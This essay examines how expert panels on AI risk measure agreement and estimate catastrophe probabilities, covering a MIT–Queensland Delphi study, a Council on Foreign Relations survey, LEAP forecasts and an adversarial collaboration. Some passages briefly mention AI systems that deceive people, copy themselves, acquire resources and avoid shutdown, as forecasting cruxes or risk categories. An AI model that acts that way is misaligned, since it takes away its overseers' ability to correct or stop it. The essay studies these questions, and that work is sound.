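But the judges' votes matter because a court has the power to overturn a law, whatever other lawyers think. Most readers care about a panel of AI experts as a sign of what experts in general believe, or of what will happen. The subtitle of Elon's report encourages the first reading. An organiser who wants to describe only the panel has to write "251 of the people we invited" instead of "experts", in the headline as well as in the methods section. The organiser should also leave out any bootstrapped interval, because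 it describes other panels that might have been recruited, which are irrelevant on this view.

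## How is agreement measured, and what does a split show?

Suppose 20 experts rate the likelihood of a scenario from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The usual summary is the median, the rating in the middle once the organisers have put all 20 in order. Many organisers add the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the ratings, or the share of experts within one point of the median. Here are three invented panels with the same median:

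| Panel | Chose 1 | Chose 2 | Chose 3 | Chose 4 | Chose 5 | Median | Interquartile range | Within one point | On the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 1 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 to 3 | 90% | 60% |
| Mild camps | 0 | 9 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 2 to 4 | 100% | 10% |
| Extreme camps | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 1 to 5 | 10% | 10% |

An organiser who reported only the median could say that the experts on any of these panels consider the scenario moderately likely, even though just two of the 20 people on the panel with extreme camps think so.

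The interquartile range shows the extreme camps but not the mild ones. The mild camps have a range of 2 to 4, the same as a panel with four experts at each rating. The share within one point is even less informative for the mild camps, because it is 100% even though nine experts lean one way and nine the other. Printing all five counts takes hardly more room than these summaries and lets readers see the camps.

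### The MIT and Queensland consensus rule

In the Delphi study by MIT and the University of Queensland, Saeri and colleagues declared a consensus if at least 90% of ratings were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. The mild camps show why the rule needs both parts, since they easily meet the first but not the second. The single cluster narrowly misses the second because exactly 60% of its experts chose the median, and one more would have made it a consensus.

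The study's supplement gives the second threshold as more than 50%, which the single cluster would pass. The captions of the figures that mark consensus mention only the 90% part, which even the mild camps would pass. Readers therefore can't be sure which version the researchers used to define agreement, but anyone can check how much the choice matters because the data are published. Organisers can best guard against wishful reading by fixing one version of the rule before they see any ratings.

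Saeri and colleagues applied the rule to ratings of how vulnerable various groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it. The panel reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median vulnerability was 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), but in only 14% where it was 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). They conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable.

Some of this difference comes from the scale. The median can be 5 only if at least half of the experts chose 5, which guarantees a lot of agreement. A median of 3 doesn't require that much agreement and can even result from disagreement, as in the invented panels with camps. Readers therefore have more reason to check the distribution behind a "moderate" result.

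Each expert rated severity by spreading 100 points over five levels of harm rather than choosing one, so the researchers reported averages instead of using the rule. They noted that experts differed most over how many points to give catastrophe.

### Learning or conformity?

Opinions usually move closer together over the rounds of a Delphi, but that alone doesn't show why. Before the later rounds, Saeri and colleagues gave the experts histograms of the panel's ratings, other panelists' anonymous comments and a summary of those comments. In the example they published, an AI system wrote the summary. Experts who didn't change the pre-filled answers kept their earlier ratings.

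Anonymity stops experts from deferring to a famous colleague, but they can still see the most common answer in the histogram and may follow it. Pre-filled answers discourage needless changes, but an expert who leaves one unchanged may be tired rather than convinced. Experts who read the shared summary but skip the full comments will miss whatever the summary leaves out.

Moving towards the group can be reasonable, because a well-informed colleague's estimate is evidence even if the colleague gives no reasons. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* discusses a theorem by Robert Aumann about rational people who start with the same prior probabilities, meaning the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence. If their current estimates and their rationality are common knowledge among them, those estimates must be identical. Real experts rarely meet these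 conditions, and the assumption of identical priors is especially doubtful. Experts who still disagree after three rounds may be stubborn or may have started from different assumptions about how the world works.

To test whether the arguments in the comments make panellists converge, organisers could show a random half of the panel only the histograms and the other half only the comments. If the people who saw only the histograms converged just as much, the arguments probably weren't responsible. To check whether the revised estimates were more accurate, the organisers would also need some questions with known answers.

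A panel can also agree because all its answers come from the same source. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) compared human economic forecasters with a panel of personas, all generated with one language model given a different description for each. The personas' interquartile ranges were mostly below 0.001 percentage points, roughly a hundredth of the humans'. Yet their forecasts were only about as accurate as the humans', with identical average errors in seven of the 16 comparisons for the main period, so their closer agreement was not a sign of greater accuracy. Human experts are more varied, but if they have all read the same few reports, their agreement is also weaker evidence than their number suggests.

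### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

A Council on Foreign Relations survey on AI and world order in 2035 produced both a strong majority and a notable split. From 30 April to 16 June 2026, the Council questioned its individual and corporate members and members of its international network of foreign policy institutes. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. Among respondents who described their backgrounds, 84% were based in North America. While 73% rated their familiarity with international relations at 4 or 5 out of 5, only 39% did so for technical developments in AI. The Council doesn't state how many people it invited, so readers can't calculate a response rate.

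Respondents used one slider to rate how coherent they expected AI governance to be in 2035, and another to rate how concentrated the ability to build frontier AI, the most advanced kind, would be. More than 80% expected governance to be more fragmented than coherent. The answers formed one broad cluster, with a median coherence rating of 29 out of 100 and a mean of 32.

On frontier AI, 46% of respondents expected the ability to remain concentrated in a few hands and 54% expected it to spread. Only 10% put the slider between 40 and 60, compared with the 20% that an even spread of answers would have produced. This resembles the invented panel with extreme camps. The median probably lies just on the diffusion side of the midpoint, where the fewest people answered, so Brandt and Segal were right to describe the two sides rather than the median.

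Two opposing answers can draw nearly equal support while most respondents choose neither. When the Council asked how large-scale protests would affect the concentration of frontier AI, 54% expected minimal effect, 22% expected more concentration, and 25% expected more diffusion.

The published coding of the sliders doesn't match how Brandt and Segal report the results. In the coding, 0 meant highly concentrated capabilities or fully coherent governance, and 100 meant widely distributed capabilities or fully fragmented governance. Yet they count governance scores below 50 as low coherence and capability scores above 50 as a forecast of concentration. Under the published coding, both results would be reversed, and more than 80% of the panel would expect coherent governance. Brandt and Segal probably reversed the scores for presentation, since they note that they oriented the charts for readability.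 The other answers support this reading. For example, only 5% thought that domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI.

Some respondents may also have moved a slider the wrong way, which would create a false cluster of answers at the far end of the scale. This can't have been very common on the governance question, where fewer than 20% of answers were on the coherent side. Since the two sliders had a similar layout, mistakes probably don't explain the nearly even split on the other question.

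### A majority that depends on age

Brandt and Segal found that forecasts about frontier AI differed widely by age. Among the 65 respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% forecast concentration, compared with 53% of the 64 aged 50 to 64 and 32% of the 95 aged 65 or over. If age were unrelated to opinion, a gap this large between the youngest and oldest groups would appear in fewer than one in a thousand random shuffles of the respondents' ages. The difference may still reflect something related to age, such as profession or knowledge of AI.

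The oldest group made up 42% of these 224 people. If it had made up 15%, with the rest divided equally between the two younger groups, the share expecting concentration would have been

0.425 × 61% + 0.425 × 53% + 0.15 × 32% = 53%.

The majority would have changed sides without a single person changing their mind. The next table shows the same calculation for other shares.

| Share of the panel aged 65 or over | Share expecting concentration |
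|---|---|
| 42%, as in the survey | 46% |
| 28% | 50% |
| 15% | 53% |
| None | 57% |

Nobody can say which of these mixes is correct. A panel drawn from AI companies would presumably have few members over 65, while a panel of former ambassadors would have many. Brandt and Segal mention age as one feature of the split, but a reader who sees only "54% expect diffusion" will not know how easily a different mix of ages could have reversed the majority.

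The governance result is more robust. Like Elon's 82%, it could have come from an evenly divided membership only if selection was very strong, which seems unlikely.

### What does "frontier" mean in 2035?

The Council defined frontier AI as AI that pushes the leading edge of what current systems can do, and told respondents that the frontier would change over time. Suppose two experts agree that in 2035 dozens of countries and companies will be able to build systems as good as the best of 2026, but only three companies will be able to build the best systems of 2035. If one expert is thinking of today's frontier and the other of the future frontier, the first would put the slider near "widely distributed" and the second near "highly concentrated". They would appear to disagree even though they expect the same future.

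The warning about a moving target supports the second expert's reading, but it doesn't specify how far behind the leader a developer can be and still count. There may be two or three frontier developers if the limit is three months, and twenty if it is two years. The survey question could instead have been how many organisations will be able to train a system within one year of the best one available in 2035.

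Brandt and Segal suggest that the split could reflect either different understandings of diffusion or disagreement about scaling laws, the observed tendency of AI models to improve predictably as developers increase their size, data and computing power. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, which they wrote for a wider audience, gives only the second explanation. It describes two incompatible views of AI development. One is that scaling laws hold and frontier AI stays expensive, and the other is that new methods make it smaller and cheaper. This disagreement may well explain part of the split, but the sliders can't show how many respondents held either view.

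The takeaways article also overstates the results on AI accidents. It reports that over 70% of respondents considered a serious accident "the most likely trigger for change". According to the results page, respondents judged how several events would affect governance, and over 70% thought an accident would make it more coherent. This doesn't show how likely they thought an accident was, or whether they thought it a more likely trigger than anything else.

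A binding international treaty received the same "more than 70%", so by this logic it could also be the most likely trigger. The Council asked what was most likely to bring about a binding multilateral agreement, and the most common answer was a deal between the United States and China. Someone could think, without contradiction, that an accident would improve governance, that none will happen before 2035, and that diplomacy is the best hope.

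Respondents may also have pictured different treaties. Brandt and Segal were surprised that 43% thought a binding treaty would concentrate AI capabilities. They suggest that these respondents were thinking of nuclear arms control, which tries to limit the number of countries with the weapons. A treaty to share computing power with poorer countries would spread capabilities instead, but it would also fit the description "binding international treaty".

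### Words, facts and values

When experts disagree about the meaning of a word, a clearer question may resolve the disagreement. When they disagree about facts, such as whether models will become cheaper to train, evidence may eventually settle the matter. Evidence alone cannot settle whether a cloud company should be held responsible for what its customers do with its computers, because that is partly a question of values.

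Saeri and colleagues consider their panel's disagreement about vulnerability largely factual and its disagreement about responsibility largely a matter of values. The second claim is hard to confirm because their definition of responsibility combined an actor's obligation to address a risk, its ability to do so and its contribution to the harm, and each expert gave one rating for all three. Only obligation is mainly about values. Two experts with the same values could rate a cloud company differently because they disagree about what its engineers can detect.

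The study's wording also caused problems. Its "infrastructure providers" included suppliers of data and suppliers of computing power, although the experts' comments showed that they saw the two as having different responsibilities. On the welfare of AI systems, the experts disagreed about whether they were rating harm to the systems or to people, so the researchers left these ratings out of the main figures. A consensus rule can't detect this problem, because people with different harms in mind may still choose the same number.

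Organisers can better identify disagreements about values by asking separately what effects respondents expect and what they prefer. In their study of AI's economic effects, Karger and colleagues asked respondents how six policies would affect economic growth and labour-force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one), and whether the government should adopt each policy. Economists expected a federal job guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy, but only 13.7% supported it, compared with 57.1% of the general public. The two groups' overall economic forecasts differed only modestly. Values probably explain much of the gap in support, although beliefs about costs, which the study didn't ask about, could explain some of it.

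### Uncertainty within experts and disagreement between them

A position on a slider also doesn't show how sure the expert is. The Council asked about confidence too, and Brandt and Segal report that respondents were humble about their predictions. Someone who put the slider near "highly concentrated" may have thought concentration only slightly more likely than diffusion. If experts forecast a range instead of a single number, researchers can measure how much of the total variation comes from each expert's uncertainty and how much from disagreement among experts.

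They start by combining all the forecasts into one pooled distribution. To draw a value from it, a computer picks an expert at random, then picks an outcome from that expert's own probability distribution. If Y is the outcome and I is the expert, the variance of the pool is

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | I)] + Var(E[Y | I]).

The first term is the average of the experts' own variances, which measures their uncertainty. The second is the variance of their average forecasts, which measures their disagreement. (A variance is the square of a standard deviation.)

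For example, one expert might expect AI to assist with 10% of working hours in 2030 and another might expect 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Both variances are 100, so the first term, uncertainty, is 100. Both forecasts are 10 points from the overall average of 20%, so the second term, disagreement, is also 100. Each term accounts for half of the total variance.

In LEAP's first report, Murphy and colleagues found almost this result across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty. Uncertainty within individual experts accounted for 49% of the variation, and disagreement between experts accounted for 51%. The median forecast for the share of American working hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 was 18%, and the middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. Experts' own uncertainty made up 53% of the variance in that forecast,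 compared with 65% for 2025, the nearest date, so disagreement made up a larger share as the experts looked further ahead.

If the two imaginary experts became more confident and halved their standard deviations to 5 points, disagreement's share of the variance would rise from 50% to 80%, even though their forecasts were no further apart. A panel of overconfident people will therefore seem more divided than it should. The share also depends on who is on the panel, since recruiting people with similar views reduces disagreement.

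The method also requires assumptions about the shape of each expert's distribution, because Murphy and colleagues collected only the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They designed the pool to show the full variety of opinion rather than to make the best forecast. Even if every expert is well calibrated, a pool made this way generally isn't, so the range from 7.3% to 34.6% should not be read as having a 50% chance of containing the outcome.

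### What do economists disagree about?

Karger and colleagues used a more detailed version of this calculation to test Cunningham's 2025 claim that people who disagree about AI's effect on the economy disagree mainly about AI, and much less about economics. The test required separating disagreement about the pace of AI progress from disagreement about what a given pace would do to the economy.

They asked for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of each economic outcome, once without any assumption about AI and once assuming rapid progress. They fitted a distribution to each set of answers. Using the respondent's probability of rapid progress, they then worked out what the respondent must expect if progress is slow or moderate. Some sets of answers implied a negative variance, which is impossible, and the researchers dropped them. Here are the results for economists:

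| Source of variation | GDP growth in 2030 | Labour-force participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the economy at a given pace of AI progress | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy at a given pace | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the pace | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the pace | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variation in the growth forecasts came from individual economists' own uncertainty rather than from disagreement among them. Disagreement about the economy mattered over 50 times as much as disagreement about the pace of AI, which is the opposite of what Cunningham concluded.

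The economists disagree about AI progress, although the 0.3% is easy to misread as a sign of agreement. A quarter of them gave slow progress a probability of 16.8% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. For rapid progress, the corresponding figures were 6.7% and 20%. This disagreement makes little difference to their growth forecasts. If rapid progress raises annual growth by about one percentage point, as the median forecasts suggest, raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% adds only 0.13 points to expected growth. The same disagreement could matter far more for a question about dangerous AI capabilities.

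The calculation also treats slow and moderate progress as a single case, so it counts disagreement about which of the two will happen as disagreement about the economy. Economists differed widely on that point, but their median growth forecasts for the two cases were only 0.6 points apart. By a rough estimate from the published figures, moving this disagreement to the correct row would shift about two of the 16.1 percentage points and leave the main conclusion unchanged.

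Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two economists who assumed "rapid progress" may have imagined different machines, because each scenario combined abilities in research, software, writing and robotics. If one pictured brilliant software and clumsy robots, and the other pictured both working well, their growth forecasts could differ because of their views on AI, yet the difference would appear in the table as a disagreement about economics. The researchers think this effect was small, because respondents whose written explanations departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. The study may also have missed the people with the most extreme expectations of AI, for whom Cunningham's explanation could still be right.

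The economists were also much less sure about rapid progress than their agreement on an overall forecast suggests. The middle half of their central forecasts for growth to 2030 lay between 2.0% and 3.0% overall, but between 2.9% and 4.5% under rapid progress. For 2050, the median economist expected rapid progress to bring growth of 3.5% a year and labour-force participation to fall from 62% to 55%. These are large changes, though the United States has had similar levels of growth and participation before.

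### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

If experts disagree because they haven't heard each other's arguments, a long discussion should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The project, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 11 people sceptical of the danger from AI and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field. All the concerned participants were experts, referred by staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by other people in effective altruism.

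Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31 hours. Participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population or the world economy at a tiny fraction of its present size for at least a million years.

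The sceptics' median probability rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by about five percentage points, but the concerned median was still more than 160 times as high as the sceptical one. The discussion didn't account for all of this small movement. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited the greater attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

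Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to agreement, because both groups could summarise the other's arguments well. Participants also searched for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5% on average, from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

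Good cruxes are hard to find for a mathematical reason. A consistent forecaster's probability today is the average of the probabilities they would hold after a "yes" and after a "no", weighted by how likely they think each answer is. If two people give "yes" the same chance, the gap between their forecasts can't be smaller, on average, after the answer than it is now. They can expect to converge only if they disagree about how likely a "yes" is. In an earlier tournament run by the same institute, experts and superforecasters often agreed about AI in the near future but disagreed about extinction, which leaves few such questions.

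The groups were much closer on a longer view. Sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and concerned participants 88%, that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a halving of the population or very low wellbeing, the medians were 30% for sceptics and 40% for concerned participants. We can't tell how much of this agreement came from the longer period and how much from the broader definition, because the question changed both. But timing was clearly important, since the median year in which participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

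Rosenberg and colleagues traced part of the remaining disagreement to different worldviews. The sceptics assumed that things usually change slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. These starting points look like the different priors that make Aumann's theorem inapplicable, and eight weeks of discussion did little to change them. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether people they respected would change their minds, so trust in their own circles may also have sustained the disagreement.

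The organisers chose the 22 participants for their strong disagreement, so the results can't show how experts in general respond to discussion. But limited movement is common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some had learned when their own theory worked and when their opponent's did, which comparing a single probability before and after would not capture.

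The sceptics could give low numbers and still be concerned. One wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

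## What have panels said about the risk from AI, and why do their numbers differ?

Two large panels recently estimated the risk from AI over roughly the same period, and the panel asked about the more severe outcome gave the higher probability. In the Delphi study by MIT and the University of Queensland, specialists gave a 21.5% chance that one type of AI risk alone would cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study's leading example of a catastrophe was more than a million deaths. Experts on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, gave answers that imply about a 16% chance of any AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2031.

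### The MIT and Queensland Delphi

Saeri and colleagues ran their three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they rated, the 272 experts spread their 100 points over the five levels of harm to show how much harm they expected in the next five years. They did this twice, first for business as usual and then for "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

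The scale described every level for ten areas of harm. These are the top three levels for five of the areas:

| Area | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 1 to 99 casualties | Up to 1 million deaths | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |
| Financial loss | $1 million to $100 million | $100 million to $10 billion | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion |
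| Infrastructure | Hospitals unable to function | Nationwide internet blackout | Several countries without power |
| Democracy | Systematic voter suppression | Authoritarian takeover | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |
| Privacy | Breach affecting up to 1 million people | Widespread surveillance | Total surveillance state |

A loss of $50 billion doesn't fall into any of the severity levels. In a pilot test, the catastrophic level began at $10 billion, but some AI-related risks already cause more damage than that every year, so the researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion, which left a gap below it.

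Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. The intervals show how much an average might vary between panels recruited in the same way.

| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
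| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

These five risks rank highest by average severity, which also counts the points for lesser harms, so they are not the five most likely catastrophes. Misalignment, in which AI systems act against people's goals, had about a 17% chance of catastrophe but isn't in the top five. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mistakenly reported that the five stood out for their higher probabilities.

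With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm (12%), power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment (11%). Environmental harm had only 34 raters, compared with up to 163 for other risks. A single rater switching from 0% to 100% would move its average by almost three points, so its place above 10% is not very secure. The experts may also have imagined quite different policies, because the researchers kept their description of the mitigations short to avoid steering the answers.

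Saeri and colleagues caution that the panel's beliefs are not calibrated frequencies. They call 10% a reference level for comparing the risks and warn that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across it. Yet in their discussion they write that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and they cite American guidelines on dam safety. Those guidelines concern the chance that a dam will fail, and an average opinion can be used to estimate such a chance only if there is reason to think it is accurate. MIT goes further in a heading on its summary page, writing that 18 risks "carry" a probability of at least 10%.

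### LEAP's ninth wave

LEAP asked about AI risk in its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

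Fifty deaths is a low threshold, about the toll of one bad train crash. Some laws on frontier AI also use it, but with $1 billion in damage instead of $100 billion, according to computer scientist Stephen Casper in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026).

Forecasts can depend heavily on such thresholds. Around the start of 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* was 25% for an event with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. The median was 75% on a similar Metaculus question with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion. Different people answered the two questions, 36 on one and 135 on the other, but the threshold presumably explains most of the difference.

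Saeri and colleagues cite the harder Metaculus question as evidence that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This is a weak test, because any probability of 2.5% or more is within a factor of ten of 25%, and all 24 risks in the Delphi meet that threshold, even with mitigations.

LEAP's experts also estimated the chance of a much larger disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) provides the overall figures in the table and the median forecast of four AI models on a similar question.

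| Deadline | LEAP experts, slow progress | LEAP experts, overall | LEAP experts, rapid progress | AI models, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 12.3% |

The AI models' forecasts were more pessimistic than the experts' at every deadline, but they also varied from model to model, from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050.

The experts gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 if progress is rapid, compared with 10% for AI alone. The institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert, and the median was about 67% with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. Dividing the 2% risk from AI with slow progress by 30% gives a total risk of nearly 7%. The experts therefore seem to have put the risk from everything except AI at about 5% in both scenarios, so nearly all of the difference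 in total risk comes from AI.

### Putting the two panels side by side

The Delphi's deadline was 2030, while LEAP's 62% covers the period to 2050, so comparing them requires a LEAP estimate for an earlier date. The median LEAP expert gave a 25% chance that an AI-driven event would happen by 2031, assuming one happens by 2050. Multiplying the two medians gives 0.62 × 0.25, or about 16%. The same calculation gives 17.5% for superforecasters. The true median might differ somewhat, because the expert in the middle on one question needn't be in the middle on the other. The institute could get an exact figure by multiplying each person's two answers and taking the median of the results.

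| | Delphi | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| What has to happen | Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities | Any major AI-driven event |
| Deaths needed | More than 1 million | 50 |
| Damage needed | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Other ways to qualify | Collapse of democracy, privacy or trust, among others | None in the published question |
| Deadline | Autumn 2030 | 2031 |
| Policy | No further AI safeguards | Whatever the forecaster expects |
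| Summary of the answers | Mean | Median |
| Result | 21.5% | About 16% |

Any single event that killed a million people or cost $100 billion would also meet LEAP's definition. If both panels had considered only such events, the Delphi's number should have been lower than LEAP's.

It should perhaps have been far lower. LEAP's experts would presumably have put the chance of a million deaths somewhere between their 16% for the smaller event and their 0.3% for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030. If the probability falls by the same factor each time the number of deaths rises tenfold, their figure for a million deaths would be about 1.5%. This is only a rough guess, partly because $100 billion in damage also counted towards the 16%. But it suggests that the panels differ by a factor of about 14 if the Delphi experts had a million deaths in mind, and are fairly close if they had $100 billion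 in losses in mind.

### Does a catastrophe have to be an event?

Axios described the Delphi's catastrophe as an event, but many of the experts' comments are about losses that build up gradually. In the study's supplement, an expert on false information doubted that anyone could keep the damage from AI misinformation below $100 billion over five years. The same expert gave the catastrophic threshold as $20 billion, a fifth of the actual figure. An expert on the loss of a shared reality mentioned the costs of the war in Ukraine, trade wars and disagreements over COVID, although few people would blame these mainly on AI. Another asked whether to count all of the harm or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI.

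PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a panelist who added up job losses in this way. If 200 graphic designers who earn $50,000 each lose a year's work to AI, the damage is $10 million, which is already "substantial" on the Delphi's scale. By the same method, AI would reach the catastrophic level if it kept 400,000 such people out of work for five years. Most readers don't imagine job losses like these when they hear that experts fear a catastrophe, and LEAP would never count them as an event.

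Cybercrime passes the threshold even more easily. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, and five more years of losses at that rate would exceed $100 billion in the United States alone. LEAP's median expert expected reported losses to rise to $46 billion a year by 2031 even with slow AI progress, and to $70 billion with rapid progress. An expert who adds up the losses and attributes most of them to AI should consider a financial catastrophe almost certain, while one who counts only a single attack costing $100 billion might give it a 2% chance.

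The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, a closely related scale for rating reports of AI incidents, includes a note that it rates individual incidents and so doesn't capture harm that builds up over many of them. In its Delphi study, the group asked its panel how severe the harm from each risk would be over five years, so the experts could have rated either a single incident or the total harm from many.

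Intangible harms cause a similar difficulty. One disinformation expert wrote that they had rated the risk by its effect on democracy because that area seemed the most relevant. LEAP had a separate question about democracy, so the 16% does not include harm to democracy. Its median expert estimated a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

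The Delphi's numbers can't show how much any of this matters, because each expert gave one set of points for all ten areas. Nobody can tell how many of the catastrophic points stood for deaths, money or lost elections. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels may not match across areas, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Researchers could sort the written comments by type of harm, but many experts may not have explained their points. Asking for a separate probability of a million deaths would have been more reliable.

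Intangible harm probably explains more of the 18% for power centralisation than of the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Its effect on the rating for dangerous capabilities is harder to guess, because that category includes persuasion and political strategy as well as weapons development.

### Averages and policies

One of two measurable differences is that the Delphi reports means and LEAP reports medians. For unlikely events, the mean is usually higher because a few people give very large numbers. If six of ten experts answer 5%, one 15%, one 20% and two 75%, their median is 5% but their mean is 21.5%, the same as the Delphi's figure for dangerous capabilities. These answers are also spread about as widely as the Delphi's interval implies.

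The real median is probably somewhat higher. It would be about 9% if the experts' answers followed a beta distribution, a common choice for modelling proportions. That estimate depends on that assumption, but anyone can calculate the actual median from the published data. If it is near 9%, the choice of average is enough to put the Delphi below LEAP's 16%.

A mean is still a reasonable choice. If two experts in ten have good reasons to expect disaster, a median of 5% doesn't reflect how high their estimates are. The median is more useful for finding a typical expert's opinion, and the mean for making every opinion count, but comparing one panel's mean with another panel's median doesn't show how the panels differ on either measure.

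The policy assumption also makes the Delphi's figure higher. Business as usual excludes new safeguards, while LEAP's forecasters could expect some. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The Delphi's figure for dangerous capabilities falls from 21.5% to 12% with mitigations. An expert who accepted both Delphi figures and considered the two policies equally likely would give about 17%, almost the same as LEAP's 16%.

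### Overlapping risks

Dangerous capabilities, one risk out of 24, got a higher number than all AI-driven events together. One reason may be that the category is very broad. It covers AI systems that can deceive people, design weapons, attack computers or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from criminals, from the system's own goals or from an accident. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. An expert with a single scenario in mind could have given it points in several categories.

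This is also why adding up the risks doesn't work. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, but it could be little more than 10% if they all described the same few disasters. The researchers didn't ask for a combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one from the 18 results. We therefore can't tell from the data how much the risks overlap. Asking for the chance of any AI catastrophe would have settled this and made the comparison with LEAP much easier.

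### The people and the answer format

The choice of panellists can greatly affect the numbers. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics gave 0.12% and the concerned group gave 20%. The Delphi's specialists rated only the risks in their own field, which probably raised their numbers relative to those of LEAP's broader panel.

Superforecasters usually give lower probabilities of extreme disasters than experts do, but they gave a higher probability for LEAP's smaller event. They like to start from past records, which exist for events like train crashes and power failures but not for the end of civilisation.

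The data from these two studies can't separate the effect of who was asked from the effect of what they were asked, because no group is known to have answered both questions. The institute could partly separate these effects by giving the Delphi's question to LEAP's members and comparing the answers of those who work on AI risk with the answers of the rest.

The answer format may also matter. An expert with no opinion who spread the 100 points evenly over the five levels would give catastrophe 20%, which is close to the highest averages in the study. Most of the experts evidently didn't do this, since an even spread has an average severity of 3 and the five most severe risks averaged about 3.5. Experts were also free to give catastrophe no points, as one expert on discrimination did by putting 70 on substantial harm and 30 on severe harm. But a box labelled "catastrophic" may have encouraged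 some people to put a few points there to be safe.

The lowest numbers in the study look like a sign of this. Even with mitigations, all 24 risks averaged at least 5%, including toxic content, for which the catastrophic level is the breakdown of society. One expert on toxic content wrote that it was unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own within five years, but still gave that outcome a small probability. An average of 5% could come from many cautious people giving a few points each, or from a few worried people giving a lot.

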